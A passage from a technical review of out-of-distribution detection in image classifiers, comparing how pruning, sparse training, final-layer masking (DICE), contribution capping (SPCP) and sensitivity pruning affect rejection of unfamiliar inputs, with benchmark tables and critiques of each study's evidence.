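All three subnetworks are equally sparse, but their AUROCs differ by up to 22 points. The search that produced the 99.7% used OOD images and favoured subnetworks that assigned every class equal probability on those images, so the figure isn't a fair estimate of what pruning can do without OOD data. Better OOD generalisation also came with worse rejection. Choosing weights to classify noisy images made the network more accurate on corrupted images but much worse at rejecting house numbers.

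### Do pruned networks drop shared features?

To support their explanation, Cheng and colleagues plotted the absolute difference between the final features of one random batch of CIFAR-10 images and one of scene photographs. Most of the differences were small in the full network and larger in the pruned one. They conclude that sparsity makes the network drop features common to both datasets.

The picture doesn't establish this. A unit that the network has dropped gives the same output for every image, so its difference would be zero, and dropping shared features would produce more zeros rather than larger differences. Pruning might instead have led the network to use the same units for more distinctive features, but larger activations would also increase every difference. For instance, doubling all the features would double the differences without making the two kinds of image easier to separate.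 A better test would use many batches, divide each difference by how much the feature varies within each dataset, and count how many features have similar distributions in the two datasets before pruning and how many do after.

Another of their results suggests that part of the benefit has a different cause. The full method also made the softmax probability slightly better at identifying the network's mistakes on ID images. For a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions rose from 92.5% to 93.2%. This test contains no OOD inputs, so features shared with them can't explain the improvement. Pruning and averaging may make the network's confidence more reliable in general.

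### Independent tests

Ayle and colleagues compared eight pruning methods, including iterative magnitude pruning. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds and used the softmax probability to reject house numbers and CIFAR-100 images. All but one method generally kept AUROC close to the full network's. They write in their abstract that sparsity can make networks better at detecting anomalies, but for ordinary classifiers their comparison mainly shows that pruning does no harm. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, pruning noticeably worsened detection of characters from other alphabets.

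The length of training may explain why Cheng and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained for 200 epochs, while Ayle and colleagues trained for 50 with a different optimiser. If pruning mainly prevents a decline late in training, it would help less when training stops earlier. Neither team tested this by pruning the same network after short and long training.

Ayle and colleagues also removed whole units, which is closer to removing features than deleting individual weights is. In a network that treats its weights as uncertain and averages several random versions of itself, removing half the units raised AUROC on house numbers from 87.3% to about 88%. In a separate experiment, an ensemble of five networks, each with 80% of its units removed, had an AUROC of 89%, the same as an ensemble of five full networks, while a single full network had 83%. Combining networks helped much more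 than removing units, so it is again important to know what weight averaging does alone.

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Unknown Step by Step*, report that sparse training makes OOD detection worse, the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' result. They studied networks that are sparse from the start. One of their two training methods, RigL, regularly removes the smallest weights and adds new connections where the gradient is largest. They argue that sparsity blocks many of the paths training could take through weight space, which makes a reliable network harder to find. Pruning a trained network avoids much of this difficulty because training begins with all the weights.

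The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the softmax probability. All values are percentages.

| Weights removed | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.9 | 89.6 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| 80% | 88.2 | 90.9 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| 95% | 86.7 | 88.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| 99% | 81.8 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 71.6 |

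In these figures, the sparse networks have a higher AUROC than the full network at 80% and 90% sparsity, although a chart in the paper shows the full network ahead of the sparse ones. Lei and colleagues took the full network's figures from the OpenOOD benchmark instead of training it alongside the others, so even small differences in training could affect the comparison. The mismatch may be large, because ODIN, a score that uses a high softmax temperature and slightly alters each input, had a near-OOD AUROC of 77.5% for the benchmark's full network and 85.5% for the network with 99% of its weights removed.

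The comparison among the sparse networks is more reliable, and it shows rejection getting clearly worse beyond 90% sparsity. Accuracy also falls, from 94.0% at 80% sparsity to 87.6% at 99% with SET, the other training method. Some of the failure at extreme sparsity therefore probably happens because the networks get worse at recognising images in general, rather than because they lose the specific evidence that an input is new.

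Lei and colleagues also provide some evidence that averaging weights over more epochs improves OOD detection. Their own method, MOON, adds an output for "unknown" to the network, gives more emphasis to training images that the network misclassifies, and averages the weights over the last 20 epochs. At 95% sparsity, its AUROC was 88.7% on near-OOD inputs and 91.6% on far-OOD inputs. Averaging over only two epochs reduced these figures to 84.8% and 86.8%.

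But keeping the averaging and reducing the extra weight on misclassified images almost to zero gave 85.8% and 87.8%, slightly worse than ordinary sparse training. In this experiment, averaging seems to have helped only with the changed loss. The result may not apply to Cheng and colleagues' networks, which have no extra output and average over 100 epochs.

### Model size and rejection

Research on double descent suggests that the relationship between width and rejection could differ from the rise and fall that Cheng and colleagues found. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes double descent as a pattern in which error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. Training loss is typically close to zero near the start of the second fall. The paper shows this pattern in a linear model and in ResNet-18s of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100.

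In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether double descent also occurs in out-of-distribution (OOD) rejection. Their theory covers two-class linear classifiers fitted by least squares to Gaussian data. They define an OOD risk based on the classifier's confidence on training and OOD inputs, and find that it has an infinite peak when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

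A small calculation shows where such a peak can come from. Suppose we fit 100 training examples whose labels are random, +1 or −1, using $p$ independent features with mean zero and variance one. When many weights fit the data exactly, we choose the ones with the smallest sum of squares. The average squared output on a new input is then

$$\frac{p}{99 - p} \ \text{ for } p < 99, \qquad \frac{100}{p - 101} \ \text{ for } p > 101$$

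| Features p | Average squared output |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 100 | infinite |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When a model has about as many features as training examples, it has barely enough freedom to fit the labels, and fitting them can require enormous weights. Any new input, familiar or not, may then get a large output of either sign. With many more features, the model can spread the fit over them and keep each weight small. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes a similar point about linear models, where adding parameters can reduce the effective number of dimensions.

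If deep networks behaved this way, rejection would be worst at an intermediate size and would improve again as the networks became wider. Cheng and colleagues instead found the best AUROC at an intermediate width. The two results may not conflict, because the experiments may cover different ranges of size, and the theory concerns confidence while AUROC measures ranking. Still, the theory implies that removing parameters isn't always safe. In the table, going from 1,000 features to 110 makes the average squared output about 100 times larger.

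### Accuracy and rejection

The effect of size also depends on the score. The results below, in per cent, are for Cheng and colleagues' unpruned networks. The WideResNet is the more accurate of the two on both datasets.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 95.0 | 95.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
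| AUROC, softmax probability | 91.6 | 91.2 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| AUROC, energy | 92.2 | 92.5 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | 90.6 | 94.3 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| AUROC, nearest neighbours | 94.4 | 94.4 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| AUROC, ViM | 94.2 | 96.3 | 81.0 | 84.0 |

The larger network was slightly worse with the softmax probability but better with ViM on both datasets, while the Mahalanobis distance improved on one dataset and got much worse on the other. The two networks differ in design as well as width, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it shows that a result for the softmax probability, which Cheng and colleagues used for most of their pruning experiments, may not hold for other scores.

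These differences suggest that higher accuracy neither always improves rejection nor always worsens it. Vaze and colleagues' *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* links better classification to better rejection. That link fits comparisons across a wide range of accuracy, such as Li and colleagues' 54 ImageNet models, and the networks that Lei and colleagues made extremely sparse lost accuracy and AUROC together. The relationship is weaker among networks that are already accurate. Late in Cheng and colleagues' training runs, AUROC fell while accuracy was still rising. A network that can't recognise its own classes will probably reject new ones poorly, but once it can, a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence of better rejection.

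### Pruning aimed at spurious features

In *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) aim to improve OOD generalisation by specifically pruning spurious features, which ordinary pruning isn't designed to identify. They consider training sets in which most images contain a misleading cue, such as a desert behind a camel, and a small minority don't. A network learns the majority pattern faster, so they treat images with unusually low loss as likely to depend on the cue. They then weaken the directions in feature space that the network uses most for those images, and remove the directions that become least important.

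Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 4.7% over other methods that alter a network's structure and up to 23.4% over methods that don't. The method doesn't need background labels, but low loss is an imperfect sign of a spurious cue. A clear photograph of a camel could also have a low loss because the animal is easy to recognise, and the method might then weaken features of the camel.

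These gains are in classifying camels correctly when the background changes. A network that ignored the desert might also be less likely to label an empty desert "camel", just as reweighting reduced similar errors on empty Waterbirds scenes. Accuracy on shifted images doesn't measure this.

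## Removing or capping final-layer contributions

Researchers can make a classifier's final layer sparser after training without changing its features or the labels it assigns. Sun and Li's DICE (directed sparsification) removes the weights that contribute least to the logits before computing an OOD score. It greatly improved rejection in their tests, but on the OpenOOD benchmark for CIFAR-10 it does much worse than using every weight. Xu and Yang instead limit the largest contributions during training so that predictions depend on more weights, and this improves rejection on the same benchmark.

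### How DICE works

DICE has three steps.

1. Average each final-layer contribution over the training images. For unit $i$ and class $c$, with weight $w_{ic}$ and activation $h_i(x)$, this average is $V_{ic} = \mathbb{E}[w_{ic}\,h_i(x)]$.
2. Rank these averages across all units and classes together. Keep the weights with the largest averages and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the logits from the remaining weights, and use their energy score to accept or reject the input.

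The average covers images of every class, so $V_{ic}$ is the weight times the unit's mean activation. Ranking units by $V_{ic}$ can favour the wrong ones. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 on images of one of 100 equally common classes and 0 on all others, while another has an activation of 1 on every image. With equal weights, $V_{ic}$ is 20 times larger for the second unit, although its activation is less useful for identifying the class.

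Once DICE accepts an input, the original final layer can assign the label, so accuracy stays the same. The table compares DICE with the energy score computed from all the weights. The values are percentages, averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, DICE | AUROC, energy | AUROC, DICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 26.55 | 20.83 | 94.57 | 95.24 |
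| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 68.45 | 49.72 | 81.19 | 87.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.41 | 34.75 | 86.17 | 90.77 |

DICE removed 90% of the final-layer weights on CIFAR and 70% on ImageNet. Sun and Li chose these percentages by testing on images of Gaussian noise, so they didn't need real OOD data.

### The variance argument

Sun and Li argue that DICE works because it makes OOD logits less variable. Let $v_i$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to one class when the input is OOD, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be its variance. If the contributions are independent, their variances add. Removing the $t$ lowest-ranked units then gives

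$$\text{Var}[f_c] - \text{Var}[f_c^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma_i^2$$

With less spread, fewer OOD logits reach values typical of ID inputs. Real contributions are not exactly independent, but most of their covariances were close to zero when measured on images of house numbers. The rest made the reduction in variance larger.

However, the formula holds whichever units are removed. Removing weights at random also lowers the variance of a sum of independent contributions, yet it made rejection on ImageNet much worse. Lower variance helps only if the ID and OOD logits stay apart. Sun and Li checked this on CIFAR-100. Without DICE, the average top logit was 6.67 higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, and removing between 10% and 90% of the weights increased this gap to between 7.28 and 8.04. The case for DICE depends on this measurement as much as on the formula, and the gap could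 shrink in another network.

### Which weights to remove, and how many

Which weights a method removes matters far more than how many it removes. In the ImageNet comparison below, every method except the first removes 70% of the final layer's weights or units.

| What is removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Weights with the lowest average contribution (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |
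| Weights with the smallest magnitude | 52.81 | 87.08 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
| Random units | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Units with the smallest weights overall | 90.80 | 49.15 |

Magnitude pruning keeps large negative weights, but DICE removes them first. Activations in these networks are never negative, so these weights have large negative average contributions. On CIFAR-100, keeping both the most positive and the most negative contributions gave an FPR95 of 59.9%, about halfway between the results for DICE and for the full set of weights.

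Varying the share of weights removed also suggests that the negative weights matter most. The last column gives accuracy when the masked weights are also used for classification.

| Share removed | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26.55 | 58.41 | 75.20 |
| 0.1 | 21.92 | 40.25 | 73.38 |
| 0.3 | 21.75 | 34.70 | 73.57 |
| 0.5 | 21.76 | 34.58 | 73.80 |
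| 0.7 | 21.76 | 34.75 | 73.82 |
| 0.9 | 21.76 | 40.10 | 73.36 |
| 0.99 | 57.57 | 75.79 | 63.28 |

Removing only the tenth of the weights with the most negative contributions (not the weakest ones) gives about three quarters of the possible gain on ImageNet and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. The layer is still almost as over-parameterised as before, so this is stronger evidence that those particular weights harm OOD detection than that having too many weights does. Sun and Li, however, conclude from a similar sweep on CIFAR-100 that over-parameterisation is harmful.

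On CIFAR-10, rejection barely changes between 10% and 90% sparsity because most weights in the middle of the ranking contribute almost nothing to any logit. At 99%, the mask removes weights the classifier needs, and rejection is much worse than without DICE.

The best share to remove can differ between networks. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested DICE on a MobileNet together with ReAct, a method that clips large activations. Removing 10% gave better results than removing 15% or 70%.

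### The reversal on OpenOOD

On the OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, DICE detects near-OOD inputs less well than the plain energy score on all four training datasets. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The CIFAR-10 far-OOD figure for DICE is the one Xu and Yang reproduce.

| Training data and network | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, DICE | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, DICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
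| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.58 | 78.34 | 91.21 | 84.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.91 | 79.38 | 79.77 | 80.01 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 82.50 | 81.78 | 90.86 | 90.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.89 | 73.07 | 89.47 | 90.95 |

The losses on CIFAR-10 are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation between training runs is below 2 points. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the same values for DICE, but it appears to repeat the benchmark's results, so it isn't an independent test.

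Different test images explain part of the disagreement. For CIFAR, Sun and Li used only far-OOD datasets, made up of textures, house numbers and scenes. Zhang and colleagues exclude one of these six datasets, a resized set of scenes, because obvious artefacts make its images easy to detect. On ImageNet, where both teams used a standard pretrained ResNet-50, DICE still improves far-OOD detection in the benchmark, though by less than in the original tests.

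But the test images can't explain the whole reversal on CIFAR-10, because three far-OOD datasets appear in both sets of experiments. The table gives AUROC on these three.

| OOD dataset | DenseNet, energy | DenseNet, DICE | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, DICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 94.0 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| Textures | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 81.9 |
| Scenes | 91.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 74.7 |

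DICE worsened rejection of scenes by 2.5 points in the original experiment. With the ResNet-18, it loses 14.6 points on scenes and also does worse on the other two datasets. A difference in the networks or in how the researchers applied DICE must therefore affect the results.

Both networks trained for 100 epochs, but the ResNet-18 had five times as much weight decay, a larger batch size, a different learning-rate schedule, and 512 final features instead of 342. Weight decay could matter because it can reduce the number of units a network uses, leaving fewer weights that DICE can safely remove. Neither team varied these factors separately, so this remains a guess.

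The choice of sparsity could also have contributed. The benchmark tunes each method on 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, whereas Sun and Li tuned on noise. However, a mask that removes nothing gives the energy score, so if the search had included that option, tuning on real images would probably have avoided a nine-point loss on near-OOD inputs.

ASH, which sets small activations to zero, also fails on this network. On CIFAR-10 it has a near-OOD AUROC of 75.3% and a far-OOD AUROC of 78.5%, worse than DICE. On ImageNet it reaches 78.2% and 95.7%, the best of the benchmark's methods that need no retraining. Zhang and colleagues observe that some methods that are very strong on ImageNet are less competitive on CIFAR.

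Milder sparsity may do less damage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* kept the largest 35% of each image's activations in VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks and rescaled the result. This changed the average error measure by less than 0.2, from a starting value above 220, for all but one combination of score and network. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping* kept only 5% to 10% of activations on CIFAR-10.

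### Negative weights as evidence

A small example shows how removing negative weights could make rejection worse. Suppose a network has one unit for cats and one for dogs. At full activation, each unit adds 10 to the logit of its own class and subtracts 10 from that of the other. A cat activates only the cat unit, while a fox activates both units at 0.7.

| | Logits (cat, dog), all weights | Energy score | Logits (cat, dog), negative weights removed | Energy score |
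| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 10, −10 | 10.0 | 10, 0 | 10.0 |
| Fox | 0, 0 | 0.7 | 7, 7 | 7.7 |

With all the weights kept, the two units' contributions cancel on the fox, so its score is far below the cat's. DICE would remove the two negative weights first, shrinking the gap from 9.3 to 2.3. Those weights lower the score of an animal that has features of both classes and so is not a typical member of either.

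On the other hand, if an OOD input weakly triggers many unrelated units, their negative contributions may be mostly noise, in which case removing them helps. Both effects could occur in real networks. Near-OOD inputs seem more likely to combine strong features of several classes, which would fit the consistent losses on them. One could test this explanation by measuring the total negative contribution to the top logit in the DenseNet and the ResNet-18, separately for ID and OOD images.

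### Spreading a prediction over more units

DICE treats the few contributions that dominate a prediction as signal and the rest as noise, whereas Xu and Yang see that dominance as the weakness.

Suppose typical images of a class have a logit of 10, and the detector accepts images with logits above 4. In one classifier, that logit comes from 2 units contributing 5 each, and in another it comes from 20 units contributing 0.5 each. If an unfamiliar image wrongly triggers one unit, its logit is 5 in the first classifier, so the detector accepts it, but only 0.5 in the second, so the detector rejects it.

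A classifier with 20 units also has more units that could be triggered, so a fairer comparison gives every unit the same chance. If each unit fires independently with a probability of 10%, the average OOD logit is 1 in both classifiers, but the chance of a logit of at least 5 is 19% with 2 units and about 7 in a million with 20. If instead 10% of unfamiliar images trigger every unit and the rest trigger none, both classifiers accept 10% of them. Spreading the prediction over more units therefore protects against isolated false triggers, but not against an input that has the whole familiar combination of features. Similarly, the shared features in the Gaussian model of Cheng and colleagues caused the most harm when they all leaned towards one class.

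### Capping contributions during training

SPCP (shaping parameter contribution patterns), the method of Xu and Yang, replaces each final-layer contribution with

$$\bar c_{ic}(x) = \min\big(w_{ic}\,h_i(x),\ \lambda\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a cap rather than a penalty strength. The network computes its logits from the capped contributions and trains on the usual classification loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a logit of 10 requires contributions from at least 20 units. The cap stays in place at test time, so a unit that responds unusually strongly to an unfamiliar image can't add more than $\lambda$ to a logit.

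The cap $\lambda$ adapts as the network changes. For each batch of training images, SPCP finds the threshold for the top $\rho$ per cent of contributions and moves $\lambda$ slightly towards the batch average of this threshold. The cap starts at 1,000, high enough to have no effect early in training.

SPCP limits only positive contributions. The classification loss depends on differences between logits, so one unit can still separate two classes by making a large negative contribution to the wrong class's logit. SPCP therefore doesn't force the network to spread all its evidence across units.

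The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD, using the energy score with and without SPCP.

| Training data | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, SPCP | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, SPCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58 | 91.57 | 91.21 | 94.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91 | 81.25 | 79.77 | 82.17 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 | 82.52 | 90.86 | 91.46 |

On CIFAR-10, SPCP roughly halves FPR95, from 61.3% to 31.7% on near-OOD inputs and from 41.7% to 20.5% on far-OOD inputs. Accuracy falls by 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and rises slightly on the other two datasets. The near-OOD gain on ImageNet-200 is smaller than the variation between runs.

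The best cap on ImageNet-200 affects very few contributions. Xu and Yang tuned $\rho$ on the benchmark's OOD validation images and chose about 30% for CIFAR-10, 0.5% for CIFAR-100 and 0.2% for ImageNet-200. With 512 units, the cap changes roughly 1,500 of the 5,120 contributions for a CIFAR-10 image, but about 200 of 102,400 for an ImageNet-200 image. They suggest that with many classes, a strict cap makes the classes compete for the same weights and become harder to separate. If so, spreading each prediction over more contributions is mainly useful for classifiers with few classes.

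The improvement on CIFAR-10 may not come from denser predictions. Two other training methods, LogitNorm and T2FNorm, remove the influence of the overall size of the logits or features. Neither directly limits individual contributions, yet both reject OOD inputs better than SPCP on CIFAR-10, with near-OOD AUROCs of 92.3% and 92.8% and far-OOD AUROCs of about 97%. A cap may also limit the size of the logits, which could explain some of its benefit.

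Training with the cap improves OOD detection more than adding it only at test time. On CIFAR-100, a cap used only at test time raised far-OOD AUROC from 79.8% to 80.6% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80.9% to 79.5%. Using the cap only in training raised far-OOD AUROC to 81.7% and left near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged. A network trained without a cap depends on its large contributions, so capping them at test time also removes useful evidence.

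Xu and Yang also tested SPCP with an extra L2 penalty on the classifier's weights, at five strengths on CIFAR-100. Far-OOD AUROC peaked at 80.9% with a strength of 0.0001, compared with 79.8% without the extra penalty and 78.2% at the highest strength, 0.1. This resembles the intermediate peak in the Gaussian model, although the gain is only about as large as the variation between runs. Choosing the strength by accuracy would again have hurt rejection, since the most accurate classifier, at a strength of 0.01, was slightly worse at rejection than the one without the extra penalty.

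### Pruning both extremes by sensitivity

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove both the least and the most influential parts of a trained final layer. They measure a weight's sensitivity by how much the energy $E$ changes when the weight changes slightly, averaged over the training images. Differentiating the energy gives a simple formula for each image:

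$$\left|\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial w_{ic}}\right| = p_c(x)\,|h_i(x)|$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. The weight itself doesn't appear. A weight is sensitive if its unit is strongly active on images that the network assigns to class $c$, whereas DICE ranks weights by their sign and size and by the unit's activity on all images.

A unit's sensitivity is the average sensitivity of its weights. Since the probabilities of the $K$ classes sum to one, this average equals the unit's mean absolute activation divided by $K$. Pruning the most sensitive units therefore removes those that are most active on the training data.

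The table gives average FPR95 on four OOD datasets for two ImageNet networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, nothing removed | 58.4 | 32.1 |
| DICE | 34.8 | 28.4 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| Sensitivity pruning, weights only | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| Sensitivity pruning, units only | 29.1 | 26.2 |
| Sensitivity pruning, weights and units | 25.9 | 25.2 |

Removing the most sensitive 0.5% of weights substantially improved rejection on the ResNet-50. Removing its most active units also helped more than removing its least active units, since removing the latter made little difference. These results fit Xu and Yang's concern about dominant units better than the idea that many weak contributions cause most of the errors.

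The most sensitive weights are also important for classification. If the pruned layer were used for classification, removing the most sensitive 1% of weights would lower accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, while removing the least sensitive 40% would lower it only to 75.1%. As with DICE, keeping the original layer for classification avoids this loss.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, sensitivity pruning didn't show DICE's reversal on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50, it reduced average FPR95 from 9.1% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.1% to 24.7% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the smaller gain on CIFAR-10 to its final layer, which has a tenth as many weights as the CIFAR-100 layer and so is less over-parameterised. But all six OOD datasets were the far-OOD sets from the DICE experiments, so the near-OOD losses might still appear on a harder test.

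The comparison with DICE also gives sensitivity pruning an advantage, because Chen and colleagues chose its four pruning percentages using 50,000 OOD images from a larger version of ImageNet. The full grid has about 3,500 combinations, whereas DICE has one setting, chosen using noise. But rejection stayed better than the baseline over a wide range of percentages, so tuning is unlikely to explain the entire improvement.

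With scene photographs from the SUN dataset as OOD inputs, pruning only the final layer of the ResNet-50 reduced FPR95 from 59.3% to 18.5%, while pruning the same share of every layer reduced it only to 40.5%. Pruning earlier layers changes the features themselves, as does pruning during training.

### Combining removal with capping

DICE and SPCP are based on opposite views of sparse predictions, but a classifier could use both because they act on different contributions. DICE removes the most negative contributions first and then the weakest, while SPCP limits the most positive ones.

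Sun and Li tested a similar combination on ImageNet by using DICE with ReAct, which caps activations instead of contributions. Average FPR95 was 34.8% for DICE, 31.4% for ReAct and 27.3% for both. However, nearly all the improvement over ReAct came from texture images, where FPR95 fell from 47.3% to 28.1%. On the two scene datasets, adding DICE made ReAct slightly worse.

Xu and Yang combined SPCP with six other methods on CIFAR-100, but DICE was not among them. The method closest to DICE was ASH, which removes small activations. The table gives AUROC for the four combinations.

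| Training | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, ASH | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, ASH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.91 | 78.20 | 79.77 | 80.58 |
| SPCP | 81.25 | 79.75 | 82.17 | 82.07 |

SPCP improved ASH, which Xu and Yang present as evidence that the two are compatible. But adding ASH to SPCP lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points and made no real difference to far-OOD AUROC, which ASH had raised by 0.8 points after ordinary training. Removing small activations apparently helped little once the cap had limited the large contributions.

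A conflict becomes more likely as the mask removes more weights. For example, the two earlier classifiers with a logit of 10 might each have 120 final-layer weights for the class, with almost all of the logit coming from the important units. A mask that keeps the largest 10% leaves 12 weights. The classifier with 2 important units keeps its full logit, but the one with 20 loses 8 of them and its logit falls to 6. A mask that keeps 20% would preserve both logits. Removing 90% of the weights worked for DICE on an ordinary CIFAR network but could be too much after SPCP, so a fair test of the combination would need to tune the mask again.
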